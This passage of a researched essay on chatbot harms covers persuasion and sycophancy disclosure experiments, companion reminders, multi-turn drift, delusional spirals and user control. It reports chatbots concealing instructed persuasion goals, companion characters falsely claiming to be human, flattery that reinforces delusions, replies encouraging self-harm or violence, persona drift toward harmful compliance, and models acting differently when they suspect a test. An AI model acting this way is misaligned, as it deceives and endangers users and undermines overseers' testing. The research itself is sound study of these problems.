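The label made practically no difference to persuasion. After adjusting for people's starting opinions and the policy in question, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points. Because an experiment can miss a real effect, they had decided in advance to count anything smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. The whole plausible range fell within that limit, running from about 2 points less persuasion to 2 points more. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it.

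The most likely reason is that almost everybody knew they were talking to a chatbot, whether or not anyone had told them, as the third column of the table shows. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

The intent disclosure roughly halved the shift in opinion, and the estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies. The effect would probably have been larger if everyone had taken the disclosure in. Only 79.1% of those shown it could recall it afterwards, and 1.4% of the label group wrongly thought they had seen it, a gap of 77.7 percentage points. If the disclosure had no effect on people who didn't take it in, dividing the 6.7-point difference between the two groups by 0.777 gives an effect of about 8.6 points on those who did.

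People who knew the chatbot's purpose looked harder for flaws in its arguments than people who had seen no notice. They also rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and found the conversation more manipulative. However, they were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages.

Many participants had probably guessed the conversation's purpose without being told, because the researchers framed it as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants who received no notice already averaged about 4.6 on a seven-point scale of how aware they were of being the target of persuasion. The intent disclosure raised this by just over half a point, and it may have worked mainly by confirming what participants already suspected. A shopper who thinks a chatbot is neutral might react more strongly on learning that it has instructions to recommend one brand,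 but the experiment did not cover such cases.

### What the result does not settle

The intent disclosure combined the goal, the position, the method and the instruction to conceal, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which of these caused its effect. They tested one model with one strong persuasion prompt, on topics chosen because people were persuadable on them, and required everyone to chat for at least two rounds. In real life, some people would read such a notice and close the window.

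They also expect that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notice. The European Commission has the same worry about identity notices, and calls the problem "banner blindness", a term from web design. Participants saw the disclosure once, for a single short conversation, whereas someone in Nora's position would have scrolled past it for two weeks.

A more serious problem is that disclosure depends on an honest operator. Participants who learned the chatbot's purpose found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A campaign that tells the truth therefore loses both persuasiveness and goodwill, so few will do so voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to be identifiable as one and to name its sponsor, but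 do not cover chatbots. An auditor could fairly easily compare a public statement of purpose with the system prompt, but an operator determined to cheat could build the slant into the model's training instead, where it would be much harder to find.

Less persuasion may not always be better, either. The notice led people to resist an argument because somebody wanted them to accept it, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't depend on whether the argument is good. The same notice on a health authority's chatbot would presumably make people resist accurate advice about vaccines. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this drawback for public bodies that want to inform people. Intent disclosure is therefore justified mainly because people are entitled to know when somebody is trying to persuade them, not because it will give them truer beliefs.

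### Warning people about flattery

Nora's chatbot was not promoting a policy. The experiment closest to her situation is Ibrahim and colleagues' test of warning labels, which they also preregistered. Each of the 2,610 participants had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a dispute they had been in, such as one over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. In every group, the chatbot was GPT-4o with the flattering system prompt from the experiments in *Science*.

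The banner above the chat varied. Some people saw no banner, and some saw a basic notice that the chatbot was AI and not human. Others saw a warning about sycophancy: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group saw that warning followed by a sentence about proven harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The basic notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, which fits the British result. The sycophancy warnings did change what people thought of the chatbot. With either warning, trust in its moral qualities fell by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and trust in its competence by 0.11. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is considered small. People also found the chatbot slightly less objective and were a little less inclined to use it again.

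The warnings hardly changed how participants saw the quarrel. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 with the plain warning and 0.09 with the longer one, neither a statistically significant change. Their willingness to apologise or make amends rose by 0.06 with the plain warning and did not rise with the longer one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warning labels change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, and that the labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

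The results justify a somewhat weaker conclusion. The 0.11 fall in trust was statistically significant and the 0.09 fall in people's belief that they were in the right was not, but the two are nearly the same size. The researchers had also decided to call a warning useless only if the plausible range excluded any improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the range reached 0.19 with the plain warning and 0.20 with the longer one, so a small benefit remains possible. The evidence against the longer warning is stronger on making amends, where the range stopped at 0.09.

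The experiment also had no group with a candid chatbot, so it cannot show how much the flattery influenced these participants or what fraction of that influence a warning might have removed. But any protection the warnings gave was small, and the longer, more alarming warning worked no better than the short one.

### Why did stating a purpose work better than warning of a tendency?

Neither experiment included the other's kind of notice, so any explanation of the difference is conjecture. Presentation may explain some of it. The British participants had to spend ten seconds on a card before they could start, whereas the sycophancy warnings appeared only in a banner, which is easy to ignore.

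The wording also differed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr stated as fact that the chatbot had instructions to change people's minds, and in which direction. The phrase "May agree with you even when you are wrong" leaves readers to decide whether it applies to them, and those who feel they are right have no reason to think it does. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that people tend to accept that a bias exists but doubt that they have it.

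The researchers offer two further explanations, neither of which they tested. The first is that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, while a warning affects only their considered judgement of the chatbot. The researchers' data fit this explanation, since no warning banner reduced people's sense that the chatbot understood and validated them. The second is that a warning may make people think they now understand how the chatbot works, and so rely on it more.

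The effect of a warning probably also depends on what a person has to do with it. It can lead users to discount what a chatbot wrote, but it cannot supply what the chatbot left out. Someone who learns that a chatbot is promoting a flat tax can withhold agreement and keep their original opinion. Someone who learns that a chatbot flatters its users can ignore the flattery, but is then left with their original view of the quarrel, which may have been the problem. If Nora had dismissed every supportive remark, she still would not have heard how the dinner looked to Eva.

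Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people a card with the flattering chatbot's instruction to take the user's side, as in the British experiment. If this made people more willing to apologise, the problem would be that warnings are too vague, and if it didn't, the problem would be the kind of influence.

Even if disclosing intent works, it would help less with ordinary products, because usually nobody has instructed the chatbot to flatter. With the update that OpenAI withdrew, an honest statement of intent would have reassured users without protecting them, since the company's own rules discouraged sycophancy. Nora could have read her chatbot's system prompt and found only a request for a warm and supportive tone. Intent disclosure suits campaigns, sales and other uses where an operator wants something from the user, but it does little about a tendency that the operator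 did not choose and may not know about.

### Reminders for people who already know

If one notice does little, an obvious response is to repeat it. The European Commission considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" where users may be in distress or may become attached or dependent, such as with companion chatbots. New York already requires companion chatbots to repeat their identity notice at least every three hours, according to *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026).

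Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may be ineffective or harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and knowing does not stop them from becoming attached. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens their attachment.

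Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could hurt users. Some users are both comforted by a companion and sad that it is not a person, and reminding them of this may make those who are isolated feel lonelier. In the most extreme case, they think a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they mention a young person who died and whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot. This is evidence that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder caused it.

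The claim that attached users already know they are talking to a machine is the best supported part of the argument. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, cites research by Smith, Bradbury and Karney on what they call "dual consciousness", in which a person knows that a chatbot cannot care but still feels connected to it. The British experiment found that people with no attachment also knew this. The claim that reminders backfire has weaker support. If users already know, it is unclear why a reminder would make them confide more, unless it brings to mind something they had stopped thinking about. In an interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo accordingly asks for research on the wording and timing of reminders rather than an end to them.

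New York's reminder must state that the companion cannot feel human emotion, as well as that it is a machine. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tested a similar message. They recruited passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum, and had them read one of two descriptions of a companion chatbot called Jackie before talking to it for 15 minutes. One description attributed Jackie's warmth to "deep mind and emotion", while the other said the same warmth was engineered, with no mind behind it.

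People who had read that Jackie had a mind were somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in step with it as a companion. The description made no such difference to whether people thought it could inspire or improve them. So what people read about a chatbot's inner life can affect how they see it, at least on first meeting. But everyone in the experiment read a description, so the difference may come from telling some people that Jackie had a mind, not from telling others that it didn't. The participants were also meeting Jackie for the first time, at a fair, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

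Providers in Europe face guidelines that call for reminders in the conversations where Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are riskiest, and the evidence on both sides is limited. The guidelines allow "context-aware disclosures", so a provider could avoid interrupting somebody who is confessing loneliness, which would not be possible with a fixed timer.

### Where a notice still matters

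All this concerns people who know that they are talking to a chatbot, but many people do not know or cannot be sure. A helpdesk chat, a voice on the telephone or an email about a booking may come from a person or a program. The European Commission says the difference is becoming harder to tell, and wants providers to omit the notice only where there is "almost no doubt left".

Identity disclosure may not make even these people harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work by Boissin and colleagues, which found that a conversation was about as persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. But someone deciding whether to confide a secret, send money or fall in love may decide differently after learning that they are talking to a machine. That alone makes the notice worth giving, and it takes almost no effort to provide.

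Some companion chatbots do not even disclose that they are machines when asked. Between 2 and 7 November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked seven chatbots on five services whether they were human. Two characters on Character.AI, one of them playing Oscar Wilde, said they were. One character on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", and another described itself as "not quite human". A chatbot on Nomi said it definitely thought it was human, but when Phillips asked whether anyone on the platform was AI, it could not say whether it was one itself. A character on Kindroid said it was "mostly" human and mentioned a complication involving time travel. Only Pi plainly answered no.

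One person ran this test informally, so it can't be used to estimate how common such replies are. Some of the chatbots were also playing characters. People who open a chat with Oscar Wilde know they won't be talking to the real one, and a user who has asked for a story may not want the chatbot to step out of it.

That defence is weaker for the character on Nastia, whose reply had no obvious fiction around it. It also leaves out users who ask sincerely. A chatbot has only the user's words to go by, so it can't tell whether someone who asks "are you human?" is enjoying a scene or has begun to wonder. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers must design a chatbot to disclose what it is whenever someone asks. This briefly breaks the illusion for a player, but it gives a person who is unsure the answer when they want it, and few periodic reminders could be as well timed.

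### Can a chatbot explain itself?

A user who asks a chatbot why it gave a piece of advice, instead of relying on notices, may not get the real reasons that explainability seems to promise. The chatbot produces its explanation like any other reply, by continuing the text so far, and this process does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the advice. Preference training does not guarantee it either, since raters can judge whether an explanation sounds convincing but cannot see the calculation behind it.

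The operator's instructions can also shape the explanation a chatbot gives. In the British experiment, the system prompt forbade the chatbot to reveal its goal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that it disclosed its assigned strategy in only one of 1,500 conversations. If a companion chatbot can give a false answer about whether it is human, users have no special reason to trust its account of subtler matters. In these cases, the chatbot was instructed to conceal something or was perhaps playing a role, so they do not show that chatbots' explanations are usually false in other circumstances. They do show that a user cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is true.

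A chatbot's reasons can still be useful if the user treats them as arguments to check rather than as a report of what went on inside the model. When Nora's chatbot picked out two phrases in Eva's message as possibly manipulative, Nora could look at the phrases and judge for herself. But she could not learn by asking whether the chatbot had picked them because of the wording or because she was the one complaining. To find out, she would have had to open a new conversation with memory off, paste in one of her own messages as if Eva had received it, and see whether the chatbot found manipulation there too.

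## Why does a chatbot that passes its tests go wrong in long conversations?

Suppose a chatbot gives an unacceptable reply to one in every 1,000 test messages, and each reply fails independently of the others. Someone who receives 200 replies has about an 18% chance of getting at least one unacceptable reply (1 − 0.999^200). Over 1,000 replies, the chance is about 63%.

But failures are not independent, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher than 18%. Failures may cluster in a few conversations. If one reply in ten is bad in 1% of conversations and none are bad in the rest, the average is still one in 1,000, but only 1% of 200-reply conversations contain a failure, and those contain about 20 each. The failure rate may also rise during a conversation. If it starts at one in 1,000 and rises steadily to one in 100 by the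 last reply, the chance of at least one failure is 67%. A single-turn test measures only opening replies, so it would give a chatbot the same score whether its failures were independent, clustered or more frequent later in the conversation.

Direct evidence shows that a model's own replies affect what it writes later. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models do tasks such as coding and mathematics with users who revealed their requirements bit by bit. They then kept the users' messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On the pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some answers would have changed anyway, because models vary from run to run. But in a check on 40 conversations with one model, replacing the replies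 raised the average score by about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only rerunning the last step.

Li and colleagues also blanked out one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one reply had made the final answer worse. More than half of the replies made no difference. The harmful ones were not especially close to the end, so an early reply can do as much damage as a recent one.

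### What the usual tests leave out

In the paper that set out the idea of interaction harm, Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in how developers test models. One is that most tests cover a single turn, so they miss harm that builds up or appears late. Another is that tests covering several turns mostly simulate attackers trying to trick the model, which Nora was not doing.

Another fault is that the tests use one standard set of messages, written by researchers or paid workers, to represent every user. Users differ in mood, knowledge and vulnerability, and some treat a chatbot as a tool while others treat it as a friend. Models adapt to signs of these differences, so a chatbot that is safe with a calm tester may respond differently to someone in despair.

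The remaining fault is that the tests measure outputs and not their effects on people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring those effects with interactive tests. Testers would start with a realistic scenario that specifies what users want and how they work with the chatbot, from delegating a task to chatting without a particular aim. They would then write down how they think a feature of the model could affect people, vary that feature, and measure the effect through questionnaires and people's behaviour. They would also have to decide whom to involve. Records of real chats are realistic but raise privacy problems and are weak evidence about causes. Experiments with volunteers are better at showing causes but are expensive and somewhat artificial, while simulated users are cheap but aren't real people. Once an experiment has tied a chatbot's behaviour to an effect on people, developers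 can test for the behaviour alone, which is much cheaper.

For a case like Nora's, testers could recruit several hundred people in the middle of a family quarrel and randomly assign each to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that asks about the other person's side, or no chatbot. After two weeks, and again after three months, the testers would ask participants how often they had spoken to the relative and how sure they were that they were right. Ideally, they would ask the relative too. The group without a chatbot is essential because many quarrels get worse on their own.

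Controlled trials work for common effects but not for rare disasters such as mental health crises. If one person in 1,000 would have a crisis during the trial without the chatbot, and the chatbot doubled that risk, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Few university researchers could pay for that, so most of the evidence on crises comes from simulations and chat records.

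### Losing track of what the user meant

A model that misreads a user early on often fails to recover. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took test problems that models could usually solve and split each into pieces. A problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs became five short messages, one of which mentions that some of the snowballs melt. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The paper's abstract reports an average performance drop of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task, while its introduction reports a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of 28%.

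The models' best attempts were only a little worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to answer before they have all the facts, fill the gaps with guesses, and then rely on their own wrong answers. This happened even in conversations of two turns, though a longer conversation gives a model more opportunities to go wrong.

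Splitting a problem also changes its wording, which might cause errors. To check this, Laban and Hayashi gave models all the pieces at once as a list. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the same check to systems that look up documents before answering, and reports that for some of them, much of the drop in performance comes from the rewording alone. Part of the apparent weakness in conversation is therefore probably sensitivity to wording.

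Newer models do somewhat better, but their performance still drops. Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li and colleagues measured losses of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real questions from patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 on follow-ups, although follow-ups may simply be harder.

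Unlike a quarrel, these tasks have right answers. But Nora also revealed her situation in pieces, and her chatbot called Eva's remark hurtful on the first day, before she had told it anything about her father's care. If models rely on early guesses in quarrels as they do in arithmetic, that first judgement would have influenced its later ones. Laban's team recommends asking the model to summarise the user's requests and starting a new conversation from the summary. This would suit a coding task, but a summary of Nora's two weeks would probably carry the chatbot's view of Eva into the new conversation.

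### A change of character

Developers train a model to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can drift away from that character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, measured this drift inside three open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. While a model writes, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took the average activations from the models' normal answers and subtracted the average from when the models played other characters, such as a hermit or a ghost. The result is a direction among the activations, and a model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

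Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The position moved only slightly during help with coding or writing. It moved much further from the assistant end when users talked about emotional problems, as they might with a therapist, or pressed the model about whether it was conscious. In a separate test, models further from the assistant end were more likely to go along with harmful requests, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

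This drift seems to depend on what the user writes, not just on the conversation's length. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but poorly predicted how much that position had changed since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). In one conversation, a few practical questions brought a model back to its usual character. Emotional conversations may therefore drift because the user keeps sending emotional messages, partly in response to what the chatbot writes.

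The researchers also found a way to limit the drift, called activation capping. If h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the assistant direction (scaled to length 1) and τ is the lowest position allowed, the software replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along v. If the position is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3v and the position becomes 5. If the position is already 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies to role-playing tricks by nearly 60% without making the models less capable on four standard tests. In one simulated chat, a user whose family was worried came to believe he was awakening an AI. The uncapped model wrote, "You're not losing touch with reality." With the cap, it responded to the same messages more cautiously.

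None of the three models was among the leading models of its time, and the users were simulated. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so a company that only rents a model from another company normally cannot add it.

Conversations between two models show how far such drift can go without a person to interrupt it. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, it settled into its own characteristic style whatever the topic. When two different models debated, they moved towards each other's styles, some much more than others. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's earlier finding that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk, usually went from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and then to writing little more than symbols. A human user may interrupt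 this drift by changing the subject, or may join in.

### The belief feedback loop

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The user expresses a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree, treats it as reasonable. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and returns with a stronger version. Because that version is now in the conversation history, the chatbot's next reply is more likely to fit it.

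Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. Its instructions varied how paranoid the user was and gave the chatbot one of six attitudes, from inquisitive to paranoid. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid partner, but the researchers acknowledge that a person might not adapt in the same way.

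A simple calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how the same chatbot could be harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. Suppose something raises a user's suspicion by one unit. The chatbot reflects a share r of the increase, and the user takes on a share s of whatever it reflects. The first round adds rs, the next adds (rs)², and so on. As long as rs is below 1, the total is

1 + rs + (rs)² + … = 1/(1 − rs).

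With r = 0.8, a user who takes on half of what the chatbot reflects ends up with 1.7 units of suspicion, and one who takes on 90% ends up with 3.6. If the chatbot exaggerates, so that r = 1.2, the first user ends up with 2.5 units. For the second user, rs is 1.08, so the suspicion grows until something outside the conversation stops it.

Real beliefs do not follow such a neat rule, but the rule fits two points that Dohnány and colleagues make about who is at risk. People with psychosis often form firm beliefs on very little evidence, which corresponds to a high s. People with psychiatric conditions are also lonelier on average, so they may have nobody to contradict the chatbot.

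### Chat records from people with delusions

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence of what happens in such exchanges. It uses the chat records of 19 people, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

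The study cannot show how common cases like these are, because of how the researchers chose its 19 records. Some people answered a survey that sought volunteers to help study how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some whose stories they had investigated. The researchers then left out records that showed no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 contain them.

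The researchers defined 28 categories of message and used a model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply them. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a 560-item sample. By this count, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and credited the user or the user's ideas with grand significance in 37.5%. The paper gives the share of sycophantic messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

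Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such talk may keep people engaged, but people who are already deeply engaged are also more likely to talk about love.

The researchers checked the most serious messages by hand. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and most of the paper says the chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases. One passage gives 17% instead, perhaps because it confuses this figure with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

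The study has no comparison group, so it does not show how often the same chatbots flatter people who never become deluded. If they do so nearly as often, flattery alone could not explain why these 19 people came to harm. Moore said in an interview for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

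### Would newer models have answered better?

Most of the chats in these records were with a model that is now old. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from 18 people's records. The researchers gave a model the conversation up to a user message, had it write the next reply, and scored that reply for 16 harmful or protective behaviours. Then they moved on to the next message in the original record.

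| Share of replies that showed the behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Helping with self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The original chatbots look worst partly because the researchers chose excerpts in which those chatbots had behaved badly. Comparing the last two columns is fairer and shows a large improvement. But progress is uneven. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

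Longer conversation histories made several behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 more of the earlier messages before an excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after accounting for the amount already in the earlier replies. Longer histories had no clear effect on sycophancy.

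This test gives stronger evidence about long conversations than the original records could, because the user's latest message stays the same and only the history changes. But the new model's replies never become part of the conversation, so it has to continue from another chatbot's words, perhaps in a situation it would never have helped to create. The test also leaves out memory features and the original system prompts, so it may miss some of what went wrong in the real products.

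Long conversations do not make every model worse. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The messages came from an invented user who was stressed and short of sleep, and whose odd experiences slowly turned into psychotic ideas about technology. Four psychology students rated each reply.

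The Claude 4.5 models began to describe the user's state as a possible clinical problem between days 3 and 6, and the two GPT-5.1 models did so on days 7 and 14. Another six models did so only after day 20. The remaining four never did: DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. Each day's message gave the models more evidence that something was wrong, so a long history can be a safeguard if the model uses that evidence.

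Models that recognised a problem did not always give useful advice. Neither GPT-5.1 model ever suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot, even after treating his state as clinical for days. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break from day 3, which Sterna and colleagues considered premature. A chatbot that reacts this early will also send away people who are just tired or anxious. The researchers ran only one conversation per model, and the scripted user never responded to what a model wrote, so the results don't show whether early advice to step away would have helped.

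### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress. It estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026, *Speaking to No One*). It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the 700 million weekly users that Dohnány and colleagues mention for 2025, that is roughly half a million people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a million in each of the other two groups.

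These numbers show that many troubled people use ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused their distress, since any group of 700 million people includes a great many who are psychotic, manic or suicidal in a given week. Brosnahan and Lipińska point out that the signs are not diagnoses, and that the data do not show whether the distress came before or after the chatbot use. Studies that link heavy chatbot use to loneliness have the same problem, because loneliness may result from heavy use but is also an obvious reason for it.

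Experiments provide firmer evidence, but mostly about the chatbot's replies rather than their effect on users. When researchers keep the user's messages fixed and change the model, the conversation history or the model's internal activations, the replies change. The user's illness therefore cannot be the whole explanation for a harmful reply, and developers can make such replies rarer. These experiments don't involve a person whose beliefs could change. Randomised experiments with people show that an agreeable chatbot can make somebody surer of being in the right about a quarrel, but this is a much smaller change than developing a delusion.

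Case reports fill part of the gap. Some describe a first episode of psychosis in people who had been using a chatbot intensively, and Sterna and colleagues cite evidence that first episodes make up an unusually large share of reported cases. This suggests that chatbots don't only attract people who are already ill. But a first episode could coincide with chatbot use by chance, and families and journalists are more likely to report a sudden breakdown than another relapse of a long illness.

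Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that neither vulnerable users nor poor engineering can fully explain the cases, because the same pattern recurs across products. They attribute the danger to the form of the conversation, which feels like contact with somebody although nobody is there. For a lonely user, leaving then feels like a break-up, but staying means ignoring what the chatbot is. This might explain why people who know they are talking to a machine still become absorbed. But the recurrence is weak evidence for this account, because researchers and journalists select cases that fit the pattern.

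There is also evidence that chatbots help some people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. Many troubled users may be better off for having somewhere to turn, even if the same type of product harms others.

Chatbots have probably made some people's delusions worse. The replies in the records are the kind that would be expected to do so, and a mechanism is well described. No one knows how often this happens, or whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The companies are in the best position to find out. They could give a new safeguard to a random half of their users a month before the rest and compare how many in each half later show signs of a crisis. This would require 23,500 people per group, which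 is too many for most universities to recruit but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

### Why a good test result may not carry over

Longer and more realistic tests would help, but their results are hard to rely on, partly because a model's output sometimes includes a remark that the conversation may be a test. A model that behaves better in conversations it treats as possible tests will look safer than it is. Even tests built from real chat records can contain clues that they are tests. Moore and colleagues replaced people's names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, and warn that these may look out of place in a casual chat.

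Good behaviour may also fail to carry over to situations unlike those in which developers trained it. Dohnány and colleagues note that a chatbot is most likely to behave as expected when a conversation resembles its training material, and may do worse with the unusual language of some people with psychosis or mania. If a developer trains a model to handle crises using single messages that state the crisis plainly, the model may do well on similar messages but badly on the three-hundredth message from somebody whose crisis has developed over weeks of conversation.

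## Does a user who can change the settings control the conversation?

If developers cannot be sure how a chatbot will behave after weeks of conversation, it matters whether the user can steer it. Nora's chatbot passed the usual check for user control because she made every decision.

### Three things called control

People use the word "control" for three powers. Operator control is a company's power to stop, correct or replace a chatbot, which OpenAI used when it withdrew the update that made its chatbot flatter users. Control of settings is a user's power to choose how the chatbot behaves. Self-direction is a user's ability to act on aims they would still hold after thinking them over. The European principle of human agency and oversight covers all three, but an assessor can check for a stop button or a settings menu much more easily than for self-direction.

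*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes self-direction more precise by defining its loss. By this definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Values here are lasting principles, not passing preferences. Relying on a machine is not disempowering by itself. For example, someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still go where they want.

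A chatbot can serve a user's passing preference against her considered aim. In an invented example, Nora decides on Sunday to be asleep by midnight that week and to ring a friend when she is upset. At midnight on Tuesday she is upset and opens the chatbot. Another half hour would give her 3 units of comfort and 4 units of tiredness the next day. On Sunday, she would have counted both in full and gone to bed, since 3 − 4 = −1. Economists often model impatience by giving everything later than the present a lower weight. With a weight of 0.7, the half hour looks worthwhile at midnight, because 3 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2.

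A chatbot that answers her warmly on Tuesday gives her what she wants at that moment but undoes the plan she made on Sunday. The plan is not necessarily wiser, since she may have made it without remembering how bad a sleepless night can be. But a company that measures only messages and ratings will learn nothing about the plan.

### What the settings can do

ChatGPT and similar products offer several controls. Turning off memory stops the software from carrying notes into later conversations. A personality setting adds instructions about tone to the model's input. Break reminders suggest a pause during long sessions. Parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's and set quiet hours or turn features off. Age prediction uses someone's activity in the product to estimate whether they are under 18, and applies stricter rules if so.

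Each of these settings gives the user only partial control. With memory off, the chatbot can still draw on earlier messages in a long conversation. A personality setting changes the tone, but in the number-rule experiment the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. A break reminder would reach Nora at midnight, when she is least inclined to follow it. A limit she set on Sunday and could not lift until morning might work better, but it could also shut out someone in a crisis.

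The operator also chooses the default settings for users who never change them. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model to make it more conversational.

Parental controls work only if parents know they are needed. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which teenagers rarely mentioned their chatbot use at home and parents overestimated the existing safeguards. Age prediction has to rely on indirect clues. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used a model to judge whether Reddit posts came from teenagers. When they checked 1,000 posts against their own labels, 95% of the posts the model attributed to teenagers were correct, but it had missed 26% of the teenagers' posts.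 A company has more information about a user than a single post, so its error rate may be lower.

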